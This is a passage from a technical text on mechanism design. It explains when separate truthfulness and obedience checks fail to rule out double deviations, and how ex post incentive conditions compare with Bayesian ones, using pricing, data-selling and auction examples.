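where the sum runs over t_-i, ω and a_-i. If this holds for all true types, reports and pairs of actions, nobody gains by disobeying after any report. With three types and four actions, it adds 24 inequalities per type. The test is sufficient but not necessary, since a liar who disobeys may still earn less than an honest player.

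*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example where separate checks are not enough. Two agents collect data at a cost of 1 per unit and then swap equal amounts. Agent 1 earns 100 if it ends up with at least 10 units, and agent 2 earns 20 if it ends up with at least 8. If both are honest, the mechanism recommends that they collect 6 and 4 units, and agent 1 earns 100 − 6 = 94. If agent 1 claims to have no use for data, the mechanism recommends 0 and 8. An agent that really had no use for data would obey and collect nothing. If agent 1 obeys after lying, it also earns nothing, but if it collects 5 units and swaps them for 5 of agent 2's, it earns 95, which is more than the 94 it earns by being honest.

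A designer needs the full condition unless they can show that agents who lie would still want to obey. *The Capacity Cost of Informational Screening* (2026) studies an adviser who cannot pay agents or compel them to act, and it uses the full condition from the start.

### Types that only scale the stakes

In the data-seller model, a merchant's profit margin determines how much the right product is worth but not which product is right. Bonatti and colleagues prove that separate checks are enough in all games of this kind. They assume that the types and the state are independent of one another, that types are non-negative, and that a player of type v gets v · π_i(a, ω) minus a payment that depends only on the reports and the state.

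As before, let Π(v') be the expected downstream payoff after a report of v' if everyone obeys, and P(v') the expected payment. Let Π_δ(v') be the expected downstream payoff if the player instead applies the rule δ to the recommendations. The proof has three steps:

1. By truthfulness, type v's honest payoff is at least v · Π(v') − P(v').
2. By obedience, an honest type v' cannot gain from δ, so v' · Π(v') ≥ v' · Π_δ(v'). Dividing by v' gives Π(v') ≥ Π_δ(v').
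3. Multiplying by v and subtracting the payment gives v · Π(v') − P(v') ≥ v · Π_δ(v') − P(v').

The right-hand side of the last inequality is what type v gets from the double deviation, so type v does at least as well by being honest and obedient. The argument works for any number of states, actions and players.

Independence ensures that Π(v') and Π_δ(v') are the same for a buyer who falsely reports v' as for a buyer whose type is v'. Suppose instead that a buyer's type is a private signal about which of two equally likely products is right. The signal is correct 80% of the time, and every buyer earns 1 from the right product. The seller recommends the product that the reported signal favours, and charges 0.5 after a report of "product 1" and nothing after a report of "product 0". Honest buyers want to obey. A buyer whose signal favours product 1 expects 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 from honesty and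 0.2 from lying and obeying, and the other type has no reason to lie. The mechanism therefore passes both checks, but a buyer whose signal favours product 1 can report "product 0", pay nothing, choose product 1 anyway and expect 0.8.

The inequality in the third step keeps its direction because types are non-negative. A negative v would reverse it, because a player with that type wants the downstream payoff to be low. In the example that introduced double deviations, the player who earns 1 by mismatching the state is equivalent to a player of type −1, apart from a constant.

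The argument can also fail when the reported type v' is exactly 0, which the assumptions allow, because the second step divides by v'. Suppose the seller charges nothing after a report of 0 and always recommends the wrong product. A merchant with a margin of 0 would follow this advice, since a player of type 0 is willing to follow any advice. A merchant with a positive margin would gain nothing by claiming a margin of 0 and obeying, but could claim a margin of 0, do the opposite of the advice and always choose the right product. A designer should therefore either exclude type 0 or require Π(0) ≥ Π_δ(0) as an extra condition.

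Under the multiplicative payoff, all positive types rank their own actions the same way. The proof still works if the payoff has another term that depends on the player's type, the state and the others' actions, because that term is the same whether or not the player obeys. A merchant's margin could therefore also affect how much competitors' sales hurt the merchant, as long as it did not affect which product the merchant should offer. The payment formula for truthfulness would change, but separate checks would still be enough.

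### Types that change the best action

A firm that sets a price is in a different position, because a firm with higher demand wants to charge more. In Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues (2023), in *Coordination via Selling Information*, a designer who knows the state asks players for their types and recommends actions to them. The paper writes θ_i for player i's type and uses t for its weight in the payoff

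u_i = −a_i²/2 + r · a_i · Σ a_j + (s · ω + t · θ_i) · a_i,

where the sum runs over the other players j. The constants r and s measure how strongly the others' actions and the state affect player i's best action. If player i knew everything, that action would be r · Σ a_j + s · ω + t · θ_i.

For example, suppose firms have no production costs and firm i sells ω + θ_i + r · Σ a_j − a_i/2 units at price a_i. Its profit then has the form above with s = t = 1. The state ω is demand across the whole market, and θ_i is extra demand for firm i's own product. A positive r means that a firm sells more when its competitors charge more.

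Types and the state are independent and normally distributed, and the paper considers mechanisms in which the recommendations are jointly normal with them. If a player of type θ_i reports θ_i' and hears the recommendation a_i, the best response follows from obedience:

1. For an honest player of type θ_i', the recommendation is the best action. It therefore equals the expected value of r · Σ a_j + s · ω, given the recommendation, plus t · θ_i'.
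2. By independence, the liar draws the same conclusions about the state and the other players, so that expected value is a_i − t · θ_i' for the liar too.
3. The liar's best action adds t · θ_i to this, which gives a_i + t · (θ_i − θ_i').

A firm that understates its demand by 1 should therefore charge t more than the recommended price. *Selling Training Data* (2026) points out a similar correction in the sale with two rounds of reports that Eső and Szentes analysed in 2007. A buyer who lied in the first round adjusts the second report so that the two reports together imply the true valuation.

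The gain from this correction is easy to calculate. If b is the player's best action, the expected payoff from any action x is b · x − x²/2, which equals b²/2 − (x − b)²/2. A liar who obeys misses the best action by t · (θ_i − θ_i'). Disobeying therefore adds

t² · (θ_i − θ_i')²/2

to the payoff from lying. This amount is the same after every recommendation and is positive for every lie if t is not zero.

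### Why the recommendation must respond more strongly to the type

Let m(θ') be the average recommendation after a report of θ', and V(θ) the honest payoff of type θ after payment. A player of type θ who reports θ' and obeys expects V(θ') + t · m(θ') · (θ − θ'), because each unit of the recommended action is worth t · (θ − θ') more to this player than to an honest type θ'. Truthfulness therefore requires

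V(θ) ≥ V(θ') + t · m(θ') · (θ − θ').

Protection against double deviations requires

V(θ) ≥ V(θ') + t · m(θ') · (θ − θ') + t² · (θ − θ')²/2.

Both conditions must also hold with θ and θ' exchanged. Adding the two versions of each inequality cancels the V terms and leaves

- t · [m(θ) − m(θ')] · (θ − θ') ≥ 0 for truthfulness;
- t · [m(θ) − m(θ')] · (θ − θ') ≥ t² · (θ − θ')² for the full condition.

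With normal distributions, m is a straight line. If β is its slope, truthfulness requires t · β ≥ 0, while the full condition requires t · β ≥ t². With t = 1, the full condition requires the average recommended price to rise by at least 1 for each extra unit of reported demand.

Payments can't relax this requirement. As in the data-seller model, truthfulness fixes the slope of the honest payoff, which here must be t · m(θ). The payment must therefore change with the report at the rate (β − t) · m(θ), and the designer can choose only a constant to add to it. With this payment, a player who lies by an amount d and obeys loses t · β · d²/2. Disobeying after the lie adds t² · d²/2, so lying and disobeying together change the payoff by t · (t − β) · d²/2. This change is positive exactly when t · β is less than t², so an obedient mechanism with the right payments is incentive compatible whenever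 it meets the slope condition.

### Two firms and a slope of 0.6

Suppose there are two firms, with r = 0.5 and s = t = 1. Each type has mean 0 and variance 1. Market demand ω has mean 10 and variance 2, so the state varies twice as much as a type. The designer recommends the price

a_i = 20 + (ω − 10) + 0.6 · θ_i − 0.8 · θ_j + noise,

where the noise is normal with variance 0.12 and independent for each firm.

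To check obedience, consider an honest firm of average demand, with θ_i = 0. Its best price is 0.5 · a_j + ω, which averages 0.5 · 20 + 10 = 20, the same as the average recommendation. The recommendation has variance 2 + 0.64 + 0.12 = 2.76, and its covariance with the best price is 3 − 0.24 = 2.76. Because these are equal, a recommendation that is one unit higher raises the expected best price by one unit, so the firm wants to follow it. If θ_i rises by 1, the best price rises by 1 directly and falls by 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4 because the competitor charges less, for a net rise of 0.6, which matches the rule.

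The rule is also truthful with the payment −8θ' − 0.12θ'² after a report of θ', where a negative payment means that the designer pays the firm. A firm of average demand then expects:

| What the firm does | Expected profit after payment |
|---|---|
| Reports 0 and obeys | 201.38 |
| Reports −1 and obeys | 201.08 |
| Reports −1 and charges 1 more than recommended | 201.58 |
| Reports 1 and obeys | 201.08 |
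| Reports 1 and charges 1 less than recommended | 201.58 |

Lying and then obeying lowers a firm's payoff by 0.30, but correcting the price after the lie adds 0.50, so the double deviation gains 0.20. A lie of 2 followed by the matching correction gains 0.80. This mechanism would pass separate checks of truthfulness and obedience even though every firm wants to lie. In this market, obedient mechanisms can have any slope between about 0.57 and 1.77, but only those with a slope of at least 1 can be incentive compatible.

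### What a lie does to competitors' prices

The slope condition is really a condition on how competitors' prices respond to a firm's report. Let γ be the change in each competitor's average price when firm i's reported demand rises by 1. With n firms, obedience requires

β = t + r · (n − 1) · γ,

because a firm's own price must respond to its demand and to its competitors' prices. The condition t · β ≥ t² is therefore equivalent to r · t · γ ≥ 0. When firms compete on price and types measure demand, r and t are both positive, so competitors' prices must not fall when a firm reports higher demand.

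A firm gains r times its own price when a competitor raises its price by one unit. Firms with higher demand charge more, so they gain more from high competing prices. Truth-telling therefore requires higher competing prices for firms that report higher demand, but the rule with a slope of 0.6 gives the highest competing prices to firms that report the lowest demand. To offset this, the mechanism must charge more for low reports, but a charge large enough to stop high-demand firms from understating their demand would lead low-demand firms to overstate theirs.

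The truthfulness check does not detect this because it covers only lies after which the firm charges the recommended price. A firm of average demand that reports −1 is told to charge 19.4 on average. Its competitor charges 20.8 on average instead of 20, so the firm's best price is 0.5 · 20.8 + 10 = 20.4. Charging 1 too little makes lying less profitable in the truthfulness check, but the firm can avoid that loss by charging its best price instead.

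The same reasoning applies when firms choose quantities and their types are production costs. Both r and t are then negative, and competitors must not produce less when a firm reports a higher cost.

### Why advice about competitors needs different prices for different reports

Substituting the obedience equation into the payment rule shows that the payment must change with the report at the rate

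r · (n − 1) · γ · m(θ).

If the advice depends only on the state and the firm's own report, γ is zero and every report can cost the same. The slope β is then exactly t. A firm that lies and then corrects its price ends up with the same price and information as if it had been honest, so it gains nothing.

If the advice to one firm depends on another firm's report, γ is no longer zero. Suppose the designer in the example reveals everything to both firms and recommends the resulting equilibrium prices. Each firm's price then rises by 4/3 for each extra unit of its own demand and by 2/3 for each extra unit of its competitor's. If this advice were free, every firm would exaggerate its demand to make its competitor charge more. To prevent this, the designer must charge a firm about 6.89 more for reporting 1 than for reporting 0. Most of this amount comes from the 2/3 rise in the competitor's price,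 because each unit of that rise is worth half the firm's own price of about 20.

This result depends on the normal distribution. With other distributions, better information can partly replace payments, as in Dai and Merotto's model.

### When the designer's goal makes the extra check unnecessary

A designer can ignore double deviations at first if the best obedient mechanism happens to rule them out. Bonatti and colleagues show that it does when the designer maximizes the firms' total profit. Firms that compete on price earn more when their prices move together, so the designer wants competitors to charge more when a firm has higher demand. In the two-firm example, the best mechanism has a slope of about 1.42, well above the minimum of 1. The designer can find it using obedience alone and then add the payments.

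Separate checks are not enough when the designer wants to help consumers. The best obedient mechanism then lowers competitors' prices when a firm reports higher demand, which makes double deviations profitable. A designer who must prevent these deviations can do no better than to tell the firms nothing. The same is true if the designer maximizes a weighted average of profits and consumer surplus, with a weight of at least one half on consumer surplus. A designer who relied on separate checks would therefore conclude that advice could help consumers, although no incentive compatible advice of this kind does.

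### When firms can refuse to take part

The right to refuse can also make separate checks sufficient. A firm that refuses still competes and chooses its own price without hearing advice, so refusing is a kind of double deviation. Bonatti and colleagues prove that, in the normal model, payments can make every type willing to report honestly and take part only if t · β ≥ t². An obedient mechanism with such payments is then also safe from double deviations.

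The two-firm example with a slope of 0.6 narrowly fails the participation check. A firm of type θ expects 201.38 + 20θ + 0.3θ² from taking part honestly. If it refuses and its competitor still charges 20 on average, it expects 200 + 20θ + 0.5θ². Refusing is better if θ is more than about 2.63 away from zero, as it is for fewer than 1% of firms. Paying all firms a fixed amount to take part would move this cutoff further out but not remove it, since a normal distribution has no highest or lowest type. A designer willing to lose a few extreme firms would conclude that the mechanism works, although all the others would still gain by lying and changing their prices.

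Participation matters even when firms cannot disobey. Some rental pricing platforms have an "auto-accept" function that applies the recommended rent. If every landlord had to use it, there would be no need to check obedience, and truthfulness would require only t · β ≥ 0. But if landlords can leave the platform and set their own rents, the stricter condition t · β ≥ t² applies again.

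## Ex post conditions: incentives that hold for every type profile

The ex post conditions require honesty and obedience to be the best plan for a player who already knows everybody's type, and this must hold for every type profile, however unlikely. Bayesian incentive compatibility, by contrast, allows a deviation to benefit a player against some types of the other players, as long as it doesn't do so on average.

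Let U_i(t_i', δ | t) be player i's expected payoff when the true type profile is t, player i reports t_i' and applies δ to the recommendation, and everyone else is honest and obedient:

U_i(t_i', δ | t) = Σ p(ω | t) · μ(a | t_i', t_-i, ω) · u_i(δ(a_i), a_-i, t, ω),

where the sum runs over ω and a. Compared with the earlier formula for U_i(t_i', δ | t_i), the others' types are now fixed instead of averaged out. The conditions are, for every player i and every type profile t:

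- Ex post obedience: U_i(t_i, id | t) ≥ U_i(t_i, δ | t) for every δ.
- Ex post truthfulness: U_i(t_i, id | t) ≥ U_i(t_i', id | t) for every t_i'.
- Ex post incentive compatibility: U_i(t_i, id | t) ≥ U_i(t_i', δ | t) for every t_i' and every δ.

The rule δ can differ from one type profile to the next, because each inequality concerns a single profile.

The coin-tossing app meets all three conditions. Its advice doesn't depend on the reports, and a driver who was told "back road" but switched to the motorway would meet the other driver there, whatever their destinations. The plan that favours airport drivers is ex post obedient for the same reason. It is not ex post truthful, because a market driver who claims to be going to the airport saves 2.5 minutes whichever type the other driver is.

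### In or Out

Player 1 chooses between In and Out. Player 1 gets 0 from Out, and In gives player 1 a payoff of 1 if player 2's type is good and −1 if it is bad. Player 2 has no action and gets 1 whenever player 1 chooses In. For example, player 1 could be an investor and player 2 a founder who wants funding whether or not the project is good.

If a mediator always recommends In, player 2 cannot gain by lying, since the report has no effect. When the good type has probability 2/3, player 1 expects 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from In and obeys, so the mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible. When that probability is 0.4, player 1 expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from In and stays Out. The mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible for any probability of at least 1/2.

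It is not ex post obedient, because a player 1 who knew that the type was bad would stay Out. Ex post obedience requires the mediator to recommend In when the type is good and Out when it is bad. But then a player 2 of the bad type gets 0 from reporting truthfully and 1 from reporting "good", so without payments, no mechanism for this game is ex post incentive compatible. Randomizing doesn't help, since both types of player 2 want In and would choose the report that makes it more likely.

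Suppose the mediator charges player 2 P for reporting "good". A good player 2 reports honestly if 1 − P ≥ 0, and a bad one if 0 ≥ 1 − P, so P must be 1. The rule is then ex post incentive compatible, although player 2 gets 0 after either report and so has no strict incentive to be honest. The mediator can give the payment to player 1 without affecting obedience if player 1 receives it whether or not they go In.

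As in the earlier matching example, the charge has to be exact because both types value the better treatment equally. If a good player 2 valued In at 1 and a bad player 2 valued it at 2, the charge would have to be at most 1 and at least 2, so no payment could make the rule truthful.

A mediator that can verify types doesn't need a charge. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, call a mediator "strong" if players can decline to use it but cannot lie to it. A strong mediator can recommend In to the investor only when the founder is good, as long as it recommends Out when the founder declines to use it. If it recommended In after a founder declined, every bad founder would decline.

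Ex post obedience is just as restrictive in the games of Dai and Merotto, where players want to raise their own actions when others raise theirs. Once everyone's type is known, such a game has a single correlated equilibrium, which is also its only Nash equilibrium, so an ex post obedient mediator must recommend it. A false report then shifts the total of the others' actions. If the player adjusts to the shift, their payoff is a strictly convex function of that total, so for every type except the lowest and the highest, either a slightly higher or a slightly lower report would raise the player's payoff. Without payments, no mechanism for these games is ex post incentive compatible, even where a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism can convey useful information.

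In the earlier example with two firms and private demand, the mediator always recommends a price of 31.19 to a firm with high demand. This price is right on average, but the firm would charge 33.30 if it knew that its competitor also had high demand, and 29.07 if it knew that the competitor had low demand.

### From ex post to Bayesian conditions and back

An ex post incentive compatible mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible for every prior over types. To prove this, take any type t_i, any report t_i' and any rule δ. Multiply the ex post inequality for each t_-i by the probability p(t_-i | t_i) and add up the results:

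U_i(t_i, id | t_i) = Σ p(t_-i | t_i) · U_i(t_i, id | t) ≥ Σ p(t_-i | t_i) · U_i(t_i', δ | t) = U_i(t_i', δ | t_i).

The prior enters only through the weights, which are never negative, so the inequality holds for any prior, even if players have different priors. By the same argument, ex post obedience implies obedience, and ex post truthfulness implies truthfulness.

*Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) uses this kind of averaging for a receiver who does not know the sender's type. If the advice of every possible sender type satisfies the obedience inequalities by a common margin, the receiver should follow it whatever they believe about the sender.

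Conversely, a mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible for every prior is ex post incentive compatible. For any type profile t, some prior makes player i certain that the others' types are t_-i. Under that prior, the average over the others' types has only one term, so the Bayesian inequality is the ex post inequality for t.

A deviation can be profitable even when player i is uncertain of the others' types. Suppose it gains g at the profile t and loses at most L at any other profile. It raises player i's expected payoff once player i assigns t_-i a probability above L/(L + g), so the mechanism also fails for some priors that give every profile a positive probability. For example, when the mediator always recommends In, player 1 gains 1 by staying Out if the type is bad and loses 1 if it is good. Staying Out is therefore profitable on average when the bad type has a probability above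 1/2.

The converse requires one mechanism to work for all priors. In the In-Out game, a designer who knows the prior can always find a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism by recommending In if the good type has probability at least 1/2 and Out otherwise, but neither recommendation works for every prior.

In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris study a harder version of this question, in which the designer may use a different mechanism for each set of beliefs the players could have. They ask when a designer who can reach a goal under all possible beliefs can also reach it ex post. For mechanisms that carry out outcomes themselves, the designer can do so if the goal specifies a single outcome for each type profile or if payments are unrestricted, but may not be able to if payments must balance.

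### Two strengths of ex post obedience

Ex post obedience supposes that a player knows the others' types, but not what the mediator has told them. In terms of slacks, it requires

Σ p(ω | t) · μ(a_i, a_-i | t, ω) · [u_i(a_i, a_-i, t, ω) − u_i(a_i', a_-i, t, ω)] ≥ 0 for every t, a_i and a_i',

where the sum runs over ω and a_-i. Call the game in which everyone knows the type profile t the realised game. If the mediator knows only the types, this inequality defines a correlated equilibrium of the realised game, with payoffs averaged over the unknown state.

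A stronger version drops the sum over a_-i and requires the inequality for each recommended profile separately:

Σ p(ω | t) · μ(a | t, ω) · [u_i(a, t, ω) − u_i(a_i', a_-i, t, ω)] ≥ 0 for every t, a and a_i',

where the sum now runs only over ω. Every profile that the mediator might recommend must be a Nash equilibrium of the realised game. Adding these inequalities over a_-i gives the weaker version. The coin-tossing app satisfies the stronger version, while the equal-thirds plan for Aumann's game satisfies only the weaker one. Players who can see each other's recommendations, as two drivers comparing phones could, will obey only if the stronger version holds.

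The data-seller model shows how the Bayesian, weaker ex post and stronger ex post conditions differ. In the earlier example with two merchants and α = 1.5, the obedient plan that is best for the merchants as a group gives a merchant with a margin of 0.3 the wrong advice whenever the competitor's margin is above about 0.69. If that merchant knew the competitor's margin was 1, it would therefore do the opposite of what the seller recommended.

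Ex post obedience requires each merchant's advice to be right at least half the time for every pair of margins. The group then does best if the seller gives a merchant the right advice when their margin is at least 1.5 times the competitor's, and picks a product for them at random otherwise. A merchant with a margin of 0.3 is right about 59% of the time instead of 50%, because the seller can no longer offset good advice in some cases with deliberately bad advice in others.

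This plan does not satisfy the stronger version, because when one merchant gets the right advice and the other gets a random product, the second would copy the first's recommendation if they could see it.

### What "ex post" assumes about the state

In these definitions, players know all the types but may still be uncertain about the state. McLean and Postlewaite (2013), in *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, give the example of an auction for an oil field. The bidders' types include what they privately know about the field, and the state includes how much oil it contains. The paper evaluates each outcome by averaging over the state with the probabilities p(ω | t), so a winning bidder can regret the purchase if the field turns out to be nearly dry.

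If the mediator knows only what the types reveal about the state, a player who knows the type profile t learns nothing new about the state from a recommendation. If the mediator has observed the state, the recommendation is evidence about it. The player learns from their own recommendation in the weaker version of ex post obedience and from the whole recommended profile in the stronger one.

An ex post obedient mechanism can therefore give advice that players would reject if they knew the state. In the investment example with an uninformed firm, the firm is the only player and has only one type, so the government's obedient plan satisfies even the stronger version of ex post obedience. The firm still loses money whenever it invests in a bad state. To rule this out, the designer must require the inequality to hold for every state as well as every type profile. Hu and Ferguson do this by recommending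 routes that form a Nash equilibrium in each state.

Whether a mechanism is ex post incentive compatible can depend on whether the model treats a fact as a type or as part of the state. Suppose that nobody in the In-Out game, including player 2, knows whether the project is good. Good and bad are then two states. If the good state has probability 2/3, a mediator that always recommends In is ex post incentive compatible, although player 1's payoffs and beliefs are the same as before.

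The mechanism in this version still depends on the probability of 2/3. An ex post incentive compatible mechanism works for every prior over types, but only if p(ω | t) stays the same.

### Double deviations for every type profile

Ex post truthfulness and ex post obedience together do not imply ex post incentive compatibility. Kearns and colleagues give an example in which two players each go to the beach or the mountain. Player 1 has a single type and doesn't care what happens. Player 2 gets 1/2 for going to the beach. A social player 2 also gets 1 for going where player 1 goes, and an antisocial one gets 1 for going to the other place.

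The mediator sends player 1 to the beach or the mountain with equal probability. It tells a player 2 who reports "social" to go to the beach, and one who reports "antisocial" to go wherever player 1 isn't going. Player 2's expected payoffs are:

| What player 2 does | Social type | Antisocial type |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly and obeys | 1 | 1.25 |
| Lies and obeys | 0.25 | 1 |
| Lies and makes the best use of the advice | 1.25 | 1 |

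For each type of player 2, the recommendations are a correlated equilibrium of the realised game, and player 2 can't gain by lying and then obeying. But a social player 2 can gain by reporting "antisocial", learning from the recommendation where player 1 is going, and disobeying it to go there too.

The stronger version of ex post obedience would rule out this plan, because a social player 2 who could see that player 1 was going to the mountain would not go to the beach. But it doesn't rule out double deviations in general, as another example from Kearns and colleagues shows. Player 1 now has a favourite place, either the beach or the mountain, and gets 1 for going there, but loses, say, 0.1 if player 2 goes to the same place as player 1. Player 2 has only one type and gets 0.1 for being where player 1 is. In the only equilibrium of each realised game, player 1 goes to their favourite place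 and player 2 goes there too, so the mediator has to recommend that.

An honest player 1 gets 0.9. If player 1 lies and obeys, both players go to the wrong place and player 1 gets −0.1. If player 1 lies and then goes to their favourite place anyway, player 2 is elsewhere and player 1 gets 1. Payments can't prevent this, since each type would have to pay at least 0.1 less than the other.

The social player gains by lying because the false report gives them a better clue about player 1's action, while the player who wants to be alone gains because the false report changes what the other player does. A mechanism that excludes both advantages is ex post incentive compatible. Suppose that each player's payoff depends only on their own type and everyone's actions, that every recommended profile is a Nash equilibrium of the realised game, and that no player's report affects the distribution of the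 others' recommendations. Then, for every draw of the others' actions, an honest and obedient player gets the highest payoff their type could get against those actions. A lie doesn't change the distribution of those actions, so no plan that involves lying or disobeying can give the player a higher expected payoff.

This argument is the exact version of one that Kearns and colleagues use for large games, where each player's report has a small effect on the advice others receive. In small games, a player's best action usually depends on the others' types, so few mechanisms meet the last requirement exactly.

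### Ex post payments

In the data-seller model, ex post truthfulness and ex post obedience together imply ex post incentive compatibility for all merchants with positive margins. The proof is the earlier three-step argument for types that only scale the stakes, with the competitor's margin held fixed.

The seller can find the payments in the same way, one competitor's margin at a time. Suppose the competitor's margin is 1 and the seller uses the ex post obedient plan that is best for the merchants as a group:

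| Reported margin | Own advice is right | Competitor's advice is right | Downstream payoff | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 50% | 100% | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Between 2/3 and 1.5 | 50% | 50% | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Above 1.5 | 100% | 50% | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Each increase in the payment equals the gain in downstream payoff times the margin at which the gain occurs. A merchant with a margin of 2/3 is therefore indifferent about paying 2/3 · 0.75 = 0.50 to stop the competitor from getting the right advice, and merchants with higher margins prefer to pay. A merchant may be able to infer the competitor's margin from the bill, but is willing to obey the recommendation whatever that margin is.

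McLean and Postlewaite trace the general method to a 1985 paper by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean on mechanisms that carry out outcomes themselves. The method holds the other players' types fixed and ranks a player's own types from lowest to highest. For each step up, it charges the amount by which the higher type prefers its own outcome to the outcome for the type just below. In the In-Out game, player 2's charge for reporting "good" is therefore 1.

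Like the earlier payment formula, the method works only if types can be ranked by how much they gain, and types that differ in several respects generally can't be ranked this way. McLean and Postlewaite cite a 2006 result by Philippe Jehiel and colleagues that when such types also affect other players' payoffs, in almost all cases only trivial rules can be made ex post truthful.

### Comparison with dominant strategies

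A strategy is dominant if it is best for a player whatever the others do. Ex post incentive compatibility is weaker because it requires honesty and obedience to be best only when the other players are also honest and obedient. The two requirements coincide when the mechanism enforces the outcome and players have private values, meaning that each player's payoff depends only on the outcome and their own type.

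To see why, suppose that a mechanism of this kind is ex post truthful, and that the other players lie by reporting r_-i. The mechanism chooses the same outcome as if r_-i were their true types. Player i doesn't care what the others' true types are, so honesty is as good for player i as it would be against honest players of types r_-i, and ex post truthfulness makes honesty optimal against those players. The argument requires every combination of reports to be a possible type profile, since ex post truthfulness may not cover impossible ones.

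The two conditions differ when a player's payoff depends on the other players' types. Suppose two oil companies have private estimates t_1 and t_2, and an oil field is worth t_i + t_j/2 to company i. The auctioneer gives the field to the company with the higher report, at a price of 1.5 times the other company's report. If both report honestly, the winner gains t_i + t_j/2 − 1.5 · t_j = t_i − t_j. This is positive exactly when the winner has the higher estimate, so honest reporting is ex post optimal.

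Now suppose that t_1 = 10 and t_2 = 4, but company 2 reports 9. If company 1 reports honestly, it wins a field worth 12 and pays 13.5. It would have done better to report less than 9 and lose the auction, so honesty is not a dominant strategy. McLean and Postlewaite call a mechanism strongly ex post incentive compatible if honesty is best for every combination of the others' types and reports.

When players choose their own actions, ex post and dominant-strategy conditions differ even with private values. If the others might lie but would always obey, and the mediator knew only the reports, the argument about r_-i would still apply. But players who disobey can produce combinations of actions that the mediator would never recommend. The coin-tossing app is ex post incentive compatible, and values are private because drivers care only about their own destination and the traffic. But if one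 driver always takes the motorway, the other should ignore a recommendation to take it too. A market driver would need 40 minutes on the motorway and only 25 on the back road.

With private values and no unknown state, requiring obedience to be a dominant strategy would leave the mediator with no useful advice to give. Suppose the other players ignore the mediator and always take the actions a_-i. Obedience is then optimal for player i only if every action the mediator might recommend to player i is a best reply to a_-i. Dominance requires this for every a_-i, so each recommended action must be best whatever the others do, and player i could choose it without advice.

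A mediator with information about the state can still give useful advice that is dominant to follow. For example, if the data seller always recommended the right product, each merchant would want to offer it whatever its competitors did.

Dominant strategies also fail when reports pass through someone who may change them. *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* (Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz, 2018) studies a planner who chooses where to build a facility, based on reports from representatives who each speak for a group of people. If there are two possible locations and a person names the wrong one, a representative who wants the best for that person should switch the report back. But if the representative will switch the report, the person should name the wrong location. Honesty therefore can't be dominant for both in any mechanism that performs reasonably well. The paper instead requires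 that honesty be best for each person if their own representative is honest, whatever everyone else does, and places a matching requirement on the representatives.

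## Choosing between Bayesian and ex post conditions

Ex post incentive compatibility requires no assumptions about what players believe about each other's types, but it rules out many mechanisms that would work on average. When there are many players, a third option is to accept that someone might gain slightly by deviating.

### Reasons to ask for the stronger condition

The designer may not know the prior. Suppose the mediator for two firms with private demand has no past records for a city and assumes that high and low demand are equally likely. It tells a firm with high demand to charge 31.19, as in the earlier example. If the probability of high demand is actually 0.6 and the firm knows this, its best price is about 31.61, so it disobeys. Obeying would reduce its profit of about 279 by only about 0.09. An exact Bayesian condition can therefore fail even when players have little to gain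 by deviating.

Players may also hold different beliefs. Suppose a platform recommends the same start-up to a thousand investors, who each gain 1 from investing if the founder is good and lose 1 otherwise. The investors put the probability of a good founder at 0.6 on average, but those who put it below 0.5 will ignore the advice. Knowing the average doesn't help the platform, because each investor acts on their own belief.

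Reports can leak. Lamba (2022), in *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade*, quotes Susan Athey and David Miller's warning that a player might "delay his announcement or spy on the other player's information". If a freight company can read a rival's entries in a shared booking system before making its own, the designer needs ex post truthfulness. If it can read them only after reporting but before sending out its trucks, the designer needs ex post obedience.

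A player who acts late may see what the others have done. In Aumann's game, if player 1 is told y1 but can wait for player 2 to act, player 1 will switch to x1 after seeing x2. The stronger version of ex post obedience prevents this, but it doesn't protect against players who act early. The coin-tossing app satisfies the stronger version, but a market driver who is told to take the back road could leave first and take the motorway. If the other driver sees this, they will take the back road, and the early driver will arrive in 20 minutes instead of 25.

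### When robustness to all beliefs requires ex post incentives

In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris separate a player's payoff type, such as a cost, from the player's beliefs about the others. A type space lists the combinations of payoff types and beliefs that can occur. The designer has one or more acceptable outcomes for each profile of payoff types and may use a different mechanism for each type space.

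If each profile t has exactly one acceptable outcome f(t), a designer who can implement f on every type space can also implement it ex post. For any profile t, there is a type space in which each player i, whatever their own payoff type, is certain that the others' types are t_-i. If player i reports t_i' in that type space, the mechanism must deliver f(t_i', t_-i), the only acceptable outcome. When the profile is t, honesty is therefore optimal only if player i likes f(t) at least as much as f(t_i', t_-i), which is the ex post inequality for t.

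Bergemann and Morris study mechanisms that implement outcomes directly, but this argument extends to mechanisms that recommend actions. Suppose the goal specifies one distribution of action profiles for each type profile. A player who is certain that the others' types are t_-i and reports t_i' then receives advice drawn from μ(a | t_i', t_-i) and can apply any rule δ to it. To rule out a gain on every type space, the mechanism must therefore satisfy full ex post incentive compatibility, including protection against double deviations.

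When more than one outcome would meet the designer's goal, the designer can let the outcome depend on beliefs. In the In-Out game, a mediator could ask player 1 how likely player 2 is to be good, and recommend In if the answer is at least 1/2. Player 1 has no reason to lie or disobey, and player 2's report has no effect. This mechanism works whatever player 1 believes, although without payments no mechanism for the game is ex post incentive compatible.

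With unrestricted payments, asking about beliefs no longer gives the designer this advantage. Bergemann and Morris show that the designer can then learn everything players believe, so the remaining constraints are between players with the same beliefs and different payoff types. These include players who are certain of t_-i, so the ex post inequalities must hold again. The equivalence can fail if payments must balance, because the designer then can't set each player's payments separately.

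### What ex post truthfulness rules out

*The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation* (2006), by Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn, Moldovanu and Zame, is the source of the earlier result that usually only trivial deterministic rules can be made ex post truthful if types differ in several respects and also affect other players' payoffs. A trivial rule chooses the same outcome whatever anybody reports.

Suppose two firms must decide whether to build a shared port, and each firm's type has two components, such as its own costs and what it knows about the size of the market. Given firm 2's type, firm 1 faces a fixed price for getting the port, so all types of firm 1 on the border between building and not building must value the port at that price. The border must therefore follow the rate at which firm 1 trades off one component against the other. Given firm 1's type, the same border must also follow firm 2's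 trade-off. Only exceptional payoff functions allow both. If each type is a single number, the conflict doesn't arise because there is no trade-off within a type.

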